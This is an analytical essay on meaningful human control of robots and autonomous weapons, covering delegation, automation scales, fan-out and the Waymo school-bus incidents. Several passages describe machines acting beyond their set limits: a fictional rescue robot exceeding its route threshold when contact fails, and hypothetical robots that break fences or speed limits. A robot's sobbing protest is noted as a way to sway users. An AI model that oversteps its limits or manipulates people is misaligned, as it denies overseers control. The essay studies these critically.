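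It is harder to say whose reasons should count. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track the reasons that really count for or against an action, not just the considerations that happen to move its operator. But he adds that if a reason holds for everyone, a robot that tracks it isn't tracking anyone in particular, so we can't use tracking to identify who is responsible.

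Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The head of a research group has a duty to mentor her students because she supervises them, so a system that tracks this duty tracks her reasons. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody holds such a role. That limit seems acceptable for a hospital or a delivery company, where roles are fairly clear. A passer-by has no role in running the robot, so this account protects passers-by only if the operator's role includes duties to them.

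### Four properties and nine principles

Tracking and tracing don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a mixed group of engineers, designers and philosophers at Delft University of Technology, derived four more practical properties from them:

- **Moral limits.** The people and the machine have an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which they ought to operate, and the machine stays inside it. Ordinary operating limits describe what a system can handle. These limits also cover what it should do, in the way that a hammer can injure someone but shouldn't.
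- **Compatible pictures.** People and machine have suitable representations of the situation and of each other, and these fit together.
- **Matched responsibility.** Nobody carries more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system would justify.
- **Explicit links.** The machine's actions connect to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One example is a car that can usually complete a trip by itself, and whose maker advertises this. The driver must still supervise it constantly, but the car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. This looks like a poor match between responsibility and ability, because the driver has to answer for lapses that the design and the advertising encourage.

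Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher also at Delft, takes a wider view. He reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and arrived at nine principles. Two are tracking and tracing themselves. The others are:

- distinguishing people close to the operation from those with a more distant influence;
- looking at the whole system;
- using the standard both to design robots and to evaluate them;
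- updating machines and people in the light of experience;
- involving everyone with a stake;
- making clear how person and machine share control;
- building in redundancy, which Calvert says the theory had lacked.

His framework arranges the people around a robot by their distance from it, with the user and any remote supervisor closest, designers, manufacturers and trainers further out, and regulators and society furthest away. To apply it, a team identifies the parts of the system, works out who can influence the robot from nearby and who from a distance, traces the chain of control, and asks how the robot responds to human reasons.

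The framework helps least with that last step. Calvert says that tracking is harder to capture than tracing and lies deep in the machine's technical design, which he leaves out of scope. The framework is therefore better for identifying the relevant people than for showing whether the robot responds to them.

### One delivery robot, point by point

An imaginary supermarket uses a robot to carry groceries along pavements at walking pace. The robot plans its own route, stops for people, and waits when something blocks its way. A remote assistant can look through its camera, send it a different route or order it to stop, but can't move it directly.

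One afternoon, roadworks block the pavement and the robot waits on a dropped kerb, the small ramp wheelchair users need to get on and off the pavement. A woman in a wheelchair is crossing the road and can't get onto the pavement because the robot is in her way. The assistant sees that the robot has stopped safely and doesn't intervene.

| Point | What a reviewer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: immediate wishes | The robot stops or changes route when the assistant tells it to | Pass |
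| Tracking: wider reasons | It waits on the ramp whether or not a wheelchair user needs it | Fail |
| Tracing | The operations manager knows it can block ramps, can suspend the service, and accepts that she answers for it | Pass |
| Property: moral limits | The limits cover snow, slopes and kerb height, but not where it ought not to wait | Fail |
| Property: compatible pictures | The robot's map and the assistant's screen agree, but neither marks ramps | Fail |
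| Property: matched responsibility | The assistant's contract blames them for obstructions that they can't clear | Fail |
| Property: explicit links | Logs connect each wait to the manager's rule and the assistant on duty | Pass |
| Principle: near and distant influence | The company has listed everyone with influence, from the assistant to the council | Pass |
| Principle: whole system | The company tested the robot alone, without assistants or busy streets | Fail |
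| Principle: design and evaluation | Tests took place before launch, but nobody reviews incidents | Partial |
| Principle: updating | The software gets updates, but the assistants get no further training | Partial |
| Principle: stakeholders | The company consulted the council, but no disabled residents | Fail |
| Principle: shared control | Written rules say what the robot, the assistant and the manager each decide | Pass |
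| Principle: redundancy | A worker can fetch the robot, but needs 30 minutes to get there | Partial |

The robot obeys its operators, but it isn't under meaningful human control where wheelchair users are concerned. Tracking is a necessary condition, so passing other tests, such as keeping good logs, can't make up for failing it. Passing the tracing test doesn't excuse anyone either. It means the woman knows whom to complain to, and it makes the manager's position worse because the manager knew about the problem.

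The supermarket could mark ramps as places where the robot must not wait, both on the robot's map and on the assistant's screen. This would set a moral limit on the robot's behaviour and give both the robot and the assistant information they lack. The supermarket could also let the assistant move the robot a few metres, or change the contract so that the assistant isn't blamed for obstructions. The reviewer should then test the same scene with a wheelchair user and check whether the robot stays off the ramp.

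### Whether control has to be live

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Nathan Wood accepts that people should have meaningful control of autonomous machines but denies that they must watch or approve the machines' actions as they happen. He calls that requirement a "ban in disguise" that would rule out existing anti-missile systems, which often fire without a human in or on the loop.

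Wood thinks people can control a machine beforehand by deciding where, when and against what it may act. An anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, engine noise and ground vibrations might mistake farm machinery for a tank. Commanders who know this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their vehicles.

Wood also argues that tracking requires too much of machines. In Wood's example, an office worker has a smart thermostat that adjusts the room to suit them, and forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat can't track this moral reason. Wood says the thermostat is still under the worker's control, and the failure is the worker's.

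A defender of tracking can answer as in the case of the mower, by applying the condition to the person and the machine together. A worker who remembered the colleague would change the setting, so the two together would respond to the reason. A worker who forgets has the power to control the temperature but hasn't used it well. This part of the dispute seems to be mostly about words, since Wood would call this careless control and the defender would say that it falls short of meaningful control.

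A more substantial disagreement is over what people must still be able to do after launch. Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a grenade, because a soldier who throws one can't control where each fragment goes. But a grenade explodes within seconds, while a drone may search for an hour as people move around beneath it. Wood accepts that precautions should increase with the time and distance between launch and impact. Wood also assumes that users are competent and acting in good faith, and excludes machines that keep learning in the field.

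On Wood's view, someone investigating the Zaporizhzhia strike would ask whether the people who sent the drone knew how reliably it could reach the propane tanks, and whom they expected to find at a city petrol station. Even if the Ukrainian account is right, the missing antenna would not by itself show that the drone was out of control.

Wood agrees with the critics of button-pressing that a person can approve a strike without really deciding on it. Wood distinguishes "will-extending" machines, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" ones, which lead the person to stop deciding. Software that recommends targets can be will-offloading even if a human approves every strike. An operator who approves 200 recommended targets in a row may have less control than a commander who carefully sets the limits of a weapon that nobody watches.

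### Whether anyone could enforce it

Zamani mainly complains that the term has not become a clear and enforceable standard. In submissions to the UN in 2024, states listed abilities that people should keep, including having enough information about a weapon, limiting its targets and area, and switching it off. He objects that the list mixes legal duties with technical features, and that not every weapon could have all the features. Some munitions, for example, can't be called back once activated. The United States has argued that a focus on "control" would obscure the real difficulties, and UN negotiators now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

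Calvert replies that the idea's breadth is a strength, because it covers designers and regulators as well as operators, and that his framework makes it usable. This answers only part of the criticism, because the framework gives a company good questions to ask but no way to tell which answers are good enough.

Zamani would keep the idea as a structure for designing and reviewing weapons, but doubts that it would work as a rule on the battlefield. A similar approach seems right for civilian robots. An inspector can enforce a specific rule such as "the robot must not wait on a dropped kerb", but not a general standard such as "the robot must answer to human reasons". The general standard helps people decide which specific rules to write and notice gaps in them.

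### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want armed forces to replace the standard of meaningful human control, which they define as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that such control wastes the machine's speed and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. Their alternative is based on mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method, using "disciplined initiative" to act independently within the leader's intent.

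One example is a fictional robot vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to hospital. The robot offers three routes, and the commander picks one with partial cover. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the robot raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time and is within its limits.

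Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The robot tries to tell the commander, but the message doesn't get through, and the robot takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through, notes that the robot has exceeded its threshold, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for the soldier it probably was. But the robot relaxed a limit when nobody could object, and the commander in the story agreed only afterwards. If the choice had turned out badly, the same freedom would look like disobedience. A strict rule to stop and wait could have killed the soldier, so the better remedy is for the commander to specify in the order what the robot should do if contact fails. For example, the commander could have allowed a delay of up to 10% in that case, which would have put the detour within the robot's authority.

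Baum and colleagues explain why robots need more explicit instructions than soldiers do. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and the subordinate's professional training covers much of what the manager leaves unsaid. An AI system has no such training, so its principal has to write down the purposes, the boundaries, the values at stake and the conditions for calling a person, and then revise them after inspecting what the system did. S. Kate Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, had proposed something similar, modelled on the advance directives in which patients set out their wishes about future care.

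The proposal is also less of a replacement than Hepworth and colleagues suggest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required an operator to watch, and a robot that follows a commander's stated intent is tracking distal reasons. The two accounts may differ over who answers for the robot. Tracing requires at least one person with the right understanding, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want to secure accountability at the level of a whole military unit, although their commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission. An army that held the unit accountable would have to make sure that someone in it was still accountable too.

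### Mindful control

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and judges deliberately. He finds "meaningful" too vague, because it can cover anything from a finger on the trigger to an engineer who coded part of the targeting years before. He also finds it too passive, since an army could install a kill switch that nobody ever intends to use. A weapon's controls could encourage mindful control by making the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack.

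Tracing requires only that a suitable person exist, so a well-trained supervisor who is looking at their phone could satisfy it. Holland Michel suggests that investigators ask whether the user was attentive, and whether they trusted the machine uncritically or dismissed it blindly. Asking these questions after an accident would help address that gap. He says that mindfulness could serve as a yardstick for meaningful control even if it never replaces the term.

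Mindfulness would leave out too much as a replacement. The supermarket's assistant could have given the robot their full attention and still not known about the ramp, because the screen didn't show it. Holland Michel doesn't say how to measure mindfulness, though he calls it a measurable standard, and an operator's state of mind is harder to inspect than a robot's map. Mindfulness is also little help in the hours after a Mars rover or an anti-tank weapon has left contact, when even the most mindful operator can do nothing.

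## Deciding what a robot may do alone and which orders it should refuse

People who can't watch a robot all the time have to decide in advance which choices to leave to it. One robot makes many different choices, and its owner may sensibly delegate some and keep others, so the question "How autonomous should this robot be?" is too broad to answer.

### The delegation decision

The decision has three steps:

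1. Break the task into functions, such as steering, choosing a route or judging what a picture shows.
2. Rate each function by how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is to decide.
3. Choose who decides, function by function.

A robot can usually decide for itself when errors are minor or easy to undo. When an error would be serious and permanent, a person should normally decide if there is time to ask. The difficult cases are those where such an error is possible but there is no time to ask, such as braking for a child. People have to decide these cases in advance, by writing a rule for the robot, keeping it slow enough that errors do less harm, or keeping it away from places where they could arise.

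The ratings don't show whether a person or the software would decide better. A person with a poor camera view and ten seconds to answer may do worse, so anyone choosing between them should compare their error rates if those are available.

Suppose a highway authority wants a drone to photograph the underside of a road bridge, and a public footpath runs beneath it.

| Function | Harm of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Time to decide | Who decides |
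|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around cables | The drone falls | No | Under a second | The drone, below a speed that people set |
| Choosing camera angles | Missing or blurred photos | Yes, by flying again | Minutes | The drone |
| Marking possible cracks | A missed crack | Yes, if an engineer looks at every photo | Days | The drone marks them, an engineer checks |
| Crossing the footpath | The drone hits a walker | No | Minutes | The pilot approves each crossing |
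| Landing on a low battery | The drone falls | No | About a minute | The drone, at a spot that people chose |
| Keeping the bridge open | A collapse or a needless closure | A closure, but not a collapse | Hours | An engineer |

The entry for cracks depends on how the authority organises its work. If it later saves money by having the engineer look only at the photos the drone marked, nobody will catch the cracks the drone missed. The authority would then have delegated a much more serious decision without changing anything on the drone. It should therefore redo the ratings whenever the work around the robot changes.

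### Scales of automation

There are many arrangements between "the person decides" and "the robot decides". In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied undersea robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten. In the form that later researchers usually quote, they are:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
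4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

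A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop after that. An operator who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

Carmakers and regulators use a different scale, from the engineering body SAE International. At level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. The car helps with steering or speed at level 1 and with both at level 2, while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself within its operating limits, but a person must take over when it signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within its limits, and a level 5 car has no such limits. The level doesn't show how broad a car's limits are, so a shuttle on one private road and a robotaxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4.

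The usual objection to these scales is that a single number doesn't show which function people have automated. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the bridge drone steers around cables at level 8, because people learn about a swerve only if they look in the log. It crosses the footpath at level 5, and the decision to keep the bridge open is at level 4 at most. The average, about 6, doesn't match the level of any of these functions.

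Sheridan himself helped to answer the objection in 2000, when he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Two robots that both wait for approval can differ greatly in how much of the analysis they do. One may show its operator raw video, while the other shows only what its software has outlined. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a ten-level scale for robots by Beer and colleagues that also focuses on how person and robot divide sensing, planning and acting.

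A single autonomy level is a poor basis for deciding what to delegate to a robot, though it is still useful for some purposes, such as determining whether a passenger can safely fall asleep in a car.

### Writing a command that binds when nobody is watching

After choosing what the robot may decide, its owner has to put the choice into a command. For the bridge drone, the command could have six parts:

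- **Purpose:** photograph the underside of the north span clearly enough for an engineer to find cracks.
- **Permitted actions:** fly, hover, take photos and retake blurred ones. Don't touch the bridge.
- **Area:** stay within 15 metres of the span and at least 2 metres from the structure.
- **Duration:** fly between 9 and 11 a.m., for at most four flights.
- **Conditions for asking:** ask before crossing the footpath, and ask if something blocks a planned view. If nobody answers within a minute, skip that photo.
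- **Conditions for stopping:** land at the marked spot if gusts exceed 10 metres a second, the battery falls to 30%, or the drone loses track of its position.

A written limit constrains a drone only if the drone's software enforces it, so each limit has to refer to something the drone can measure. A drone that can estimate the wind can obey a limit on gusts, but "Stop if it becomes dangerous" leaves the drone to determine what is dangerous. Before the first flight, the team can test each limit by triggering it, for example by feeding the drone a false battery reading and checking whether it lands.

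The instruction about unanswered questions is easy to leave out. The orders to the fictional robot vehicle in the proposal for meaningful human command did not include it.

The purpose is the hardest part of the command to enforce. Many drones can't interpret a sentence about cracks, and with those drones the purpose is mainly for the people who write the other five parts and who check the photos afterwards. It is still worth including because, if scaffolding hides half the span, a pilot who knows what the photos are for can tell that photos of the other half won't be enough.

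Diplomats have drafted similar limits for weapons. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), asks states to make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. One way is to limit the weapon's types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. The last limit is worth copying for civilian robots, because capping how many times a robot may act by itself limits the damage it can do by repeating a mistake.

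A newer draft would prohibit using such weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) treats this as a practical form of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The same test works for the drone. If the authority can't say where the drone might come down, it isn't ready to send it. The UN texts are still drafts. In November 2026 the states gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

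### Limits that vary with the weapon

Advance limits may be enough for a bridge inspection. Whether they can ever be enough for a weapon is more controversial. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argue that no single rule suits every weapon and every use. They use a slightly modified version of a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

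1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after the planning or activation stage.

The objection about a single number has less force here, because Sharkey's scale covers only the selection and attack of targets.

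Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent breaches of the laws of war, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property. They reject a Dutch proposal to place human control at the planning stage, because planners can't assess targets that turn up only after launch. But they think it would be too strict to demand the same close control of a system that shoots down incoming rockets.

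They propose a default with exceptions. Normally a person should select the target, with or without suggestions from a program. States could agree on exceptions in the form of if-then rules, which depend on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works:

- If planners already know the target and can map it with reasonable certainty, a person's approval before the attack may be enough.
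- The same applies to targets that turn up in a well-structured setting, if a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there.
- If the weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it, supervision with the power to abort may be enough. Their examples include Israel's Iron Dome.
- If the weapon loiters, learns or flies in a swarm, people should keep closer control, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

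They rule out attacks with no human involvement after activation. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is correct, that drone would be illegal under their scheme because nobody approved the attack on the tanks, even though its planners chose the petrol station in advance.

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco thinks this debate focuses too much on the last moment before a strike. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she imagines a Reaper drone that finds an enemy vehicle in a remote place. The drone's software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts the operator to approve a strike. The operator is still deciding when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco says that whether the operator had meaningful control is the wrong question, and that investigators should also look at the developers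 and at the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that developers, commanders and operators all exercise judgement over a weapon. Developers do so when they choose training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit its area, time and targets. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and end its attacks, but in some ways they have the least control, and a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Developers can also influence how operators act. In the article's example, an operator may respond differently to a screen that shows a 95% chance that the target is an enemy than to one that shows a 5% chance that it isn't.

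The two views conflict less than they seem to. Amoroso and Tamburrini relax their default for mapped targets because people have already made the decision at the planning stage. They also want rules on training and design. In Trabucco's story, the drone asks for approval, as at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, then treats silence as consent, as at level 6. Whoever designed the drone or approved its settings made that error months earlier, not the operator.

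Amoroso and Tamburrini say that good decisions early on can't replace a decision at the end. Trabucco, by contrast, thinks that requiring a person to authorise each attack defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon, but she declines to say that the earlier stages add up to meaningful control. An army therefore has a good list of stages at which to exercise judgement, but no way to tell when it has exercised enough. Where civilians may be present, requiring a person's decision before each attack seems safer, even though the person may decide badly. The list is more useful for finding out why someone decided badly.

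### Checks before a robot obeys

Limits on area and time don't help when the order itself is a mistake. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked on this problem at Tufts University, give several examples in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. A distracted cook tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that the robot is still standing at the hot stove. A prankster orders a care robot to fetch a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a park bench.

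They programmed a small humanoid robot to run through five questions before it carries out an order:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Is it able to right now?
4. Does its role or its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
5. Would doing it break a norm, including the norm against needless damage?

The fourth question would stop the pizza order, because the prankster has no authority over the care robot. The fifth would stop the olive oil command if the robot knows what a hot stove does to oil. That is a big condition, because the checks work only if somebody has given the robot the relevant knowledge.

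In an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, a robot stood near the edge of a table and a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined and gave the reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot said it was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it. The robot agreed, and at the next order it walked off the edge into the person's arms. It had no way to check the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz admit that a malicious person could have let it fall.

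They also studied how people react to a robot that objects. A robot built a tower of cans, said it was proud of it, and was then told to knock it down. When the robot obeyed at once, everybody gave the order. When it protested, and finally knelt and made sobbing sounds, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. A robot's objection can therefore change what people do, at least in a small study with nothing at stake. But the robot gave them no new information about the tower's value to anyone, so a company could misuse the same sobbing, for example to stop people from cancelling a subscription.

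### Intelligent disobedience

Mirsky wants robots to do more than check single orders. The model is the guide dog, which learns to disobey an order to step into the road when a car is coming. Mirsky and Peter Stone break this ability into five parts. The robot has standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe. It works out what the handler wants now and how the handler plans to get it. It then checks whether that plan fits both sets of goals. If the plan doesn't fit, the robot mediates, for example by asking a question, proposing another plan or overriding the order.

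A robot can object earlier if it infers the plan behind an order. For example, a guide robot's handler may ask for a turn that is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't use. A robot that checked only this order would find no problem, but one that had inferred the whole route could suggest another straight away.

Mirsky also considers the objection that a robot can't really disobey because its developers programmed the refusal, and replies that the robot disobeys its user, not its developers. This seems right, so a refusal isn't evidence that a robot has escaped human command. A guide robot that won't cross the road is following someone's earlier instruction instead of its user's present one. An investigator should therefore ask who gave the earlier instruction and whether the user knew about it.

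Mirsky's scale of disobedience covers both refusing to act and exceeding set limits. At the lower levels, a robot vacuum cleaner refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path. At higher levels, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and a car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. The warehouse robot and the car break the kind of limit that makes a command binding when nobody is watching the machine.

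Mirsky says researchers should start with settings where the robot and person share the same objectives, define clearly where the robot may act by itself, and leave ultimate control with human designers. Mirsky also warns that someone could get around a robot's safeguards by exploiting its capacity to disobey. For example, the prankster in the park might not need authority over the care robot if he could convince it that an emergency required leaving.

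### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo robotaxi faced a real version of the table-edge problem on 12 January 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop and stay stopped.

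The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three others drove past the bus. The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

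Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor an outdated picture seems likely to explain the agent's answer. The office says the staff without US licences work abroad, and this agent was in Michigan. The bus also seems to have had its signals on both before the question and after the answer, so a slightly late picture would have shown them too.

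Waymo's letter to Markey states that the driving system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but the agent in Austin supplied a false fact rather than a path. With that fact in place, an ordinary path down the street may have looked clear and legal, and a check for obstacles would not catch the error. Like the robot on the table, the car had stopped correctly and then moved because of a person's assurance.

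The incident also illustrates the problem with describing a robot's autonomy by a single level. Waymo classes the car as SAE level 4, and in Austin the software did all the steering and braking, but a person made the judgement that everything else depended on.

### Bad orders obeyed and good rules overruled

A few months before the Austin incident, Waymo's cars had passed school buses without any mistake by an agent, so relying more on the car's own judgement may not be the remedy. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. As a result, some cars that were waiting for a school bus determined that they might be in its way and drove on. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November.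 There were no collisions.

These cars broke the good rule of staying put until the signals stop in order to pursue a goal that makes sense in other situations. Mirsky's consistency check wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since the software did compare two goals but misjudged the situation and gave priority to the wrong one.

Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. But the problem continued, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The agency hasn't established what caused the incidents, so it isn't clear how many resemble the Austin case and how many resemble the earlier ones.

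Let *p* be the probability that an order is bad, *B* the harm of obeying a bad order, and *G* the harm of refusing a good one. Refusing does less expected harm than obeying when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is when *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*B* + *G*). Suppose wrongly passing a school bus is on average 1,000 times as bad as waiting a minute without need. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should stay where it is unless it is at least 99.9% sure that it may go. If someone asks the bridge drone to retake a photo, *B* and *G* are both tiny, so the drone may as well obey.

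The weakness of the calculation is that the robot's own software has to estimate the probability and the harms, which is what went wrong in autumn 2025. A software flaw is also present in every car that runs the software, while an agent's wrong answer affects one car. This is a reason to be more careful about letting robots overrule good rules than about letting them obey an occasional bad order, at least when the two errors would do similar harm.

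It also matters whether the robot refuses by holding still or by doing something people have forbidden. A robot that wrongly holds still usually wastes time, so for most robots, either the person or the robot should be able to keep it from moving, and both should have to agree before it goes ahead in a dangerous place. In Austin, the agent's "No" would not have been enough to let the car proceed if its own cameras still gave it reason to think the signals were on. If the owners of Mirsky's warehouse robot want it to break through the fence in a fire, they should put that exception into its command beforehand. An order to stop needs stricter treatment, because a robot that can argue with it takes away people's last way of correcting it.

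Under this rule, cars that wait until both sides agree will sometimes block the road, as they did in the San Francisco blackout, and companies will need more staff to respond to them. Stopping is also not always the cautious choice. A surgical robot can't freeze halfway through a stitch, and the passengers in Wuhan were not safe in a car stopped on an expressway. In such situations, the command has to specify a safer action than stopping.

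## How many robots one person can supervise, and over what delay

Requiring a robot to ask before it acts creates work for a person who usually supervises other robots too. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively at once. It depends mainly on how long each robot can work alone and how long each contact takes. Connection delay can also matter, especially if the person is steering the robot.

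### Deriving fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich observe in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot tends to perform worse the longer its user ignores it. Their simplest example is a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree, then stands there until the user sets a new direction. A robot's neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below a level the user has chosen as acceptable. Its interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

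Suppose the neglect time is 20 minutes and the interaction time is one minute. An operator who has just finished with one robot has 20 minutes before it needs help again, which is long enough to spend a minute on each of 20 others. That makes 21 robots in all:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 20 ÷ 1 + 1 = 21

A teleoperated robot has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1. The formula can't give a result below 1, so it can't describe a Mars rover that works alone for hours but needs a team of engineers to plan its day.

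A robot's neglect time can increase without the robot getting better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next tree. They also imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but its user could need so long to write each instruction that fan-out would fall. The owner can also raise the calculated fan-out by accepting worse performance. A buyer therefore can't tell how many staff to hire just from a manufacturer's claim that a robot runs for hours by itself.

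### Why the real number is lower

The figure of 21 assumes that the robots need help strictly in turn and that the operator switches between them instantly and never rests.

Switching takes time because the operator has to choose the next robot and work out what has happened to it before planning anything. If that adds half a minute to each contact, fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or about 14. Software can choose the next robot, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard sees waving trees. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on groups of humanoid robots, describes a newer method, Fleet-DAgger, that directs the operator to the robots with the highest risk or uncertainty. The method assumes identical robots and does not account for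 network delay.

Several robots can also need help at once. If 21 robots each need one minute of help in every 21, but at random times, there is about a 36% chance at any moment that none of them needs help and a 26% chance that at least two do. The operator can't use the idle time to deal with later requests in advance.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that robots spend waiting to the formula:

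fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example also waits a minute and a half for attention, the result is 20 ÷ (1.5 + 1.5) + 1, or between 7 and 8 robots. The correction is rough because the waiting time depends on how many robots there are. Cummings and Mitchell offer the estimate as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Counting the time that drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. Most of the waiting came from problems that the operator hadn't noticed. One version of the software predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but people who used it became so absorbed in improving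 the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The experiment is evidence that waiting lowers fan-out, but only three people used each version, so the percentages may not carry over to other robots.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example should supervise no more than 14 robots, even without any switching or waiting.

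*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If each check takes one minute, an operator who checks every five minutes on robots that could work alone for 20 can supervise only six of them (5 ÷ 1 + 1). In the study, the two most common models of fan-out both overestimated how many robots an operator could supervise. If the paper is right, a company might gain as much by teaching its operators what the robots can do as by improving the robots.

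Estimates based on a single robot can be especially optimistic. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to help one robot while it learned four handling tasks. Ten such robots would keep one operator busy for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. With the same measurements, the basic formula would allow one person to supervise at least 33 robots, and 118 on the easiest task. But *Reverse to Advance* states that its averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times", and nobody tested the estimate with ten robots. *HELP* (2026) describes a working set-up for training robots in which two people supervise 12. One wears a virtual reality headset and takes over robots that get into difficulty, while the other walks the floor, watching the robots and resetting them.

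### When every car asks at once

A robotaxi company's cars send requests to a shared pool of human agents, rather than each car having an assigned person. This works well as long as the cars run into trouble for unrelated reasons. The rates in the following calculation are assumptions, not company figures.

Suppose 70 agents, about as many as Waymo had on duty in February 2026, each take 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 200 arrive each minute, so the queue at first grows by 60 a minute.

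The growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car drives for five minutes after an answer before asking again, the queue stops growing when 700 cars are driving, since they send 140 requests a minute. The other 300 are waiting for an answer or receiving one, which takes each car a little over two minutes (300 ÷ 140). The queue would reach nearly two-thirds of its final length in the first five minutes.

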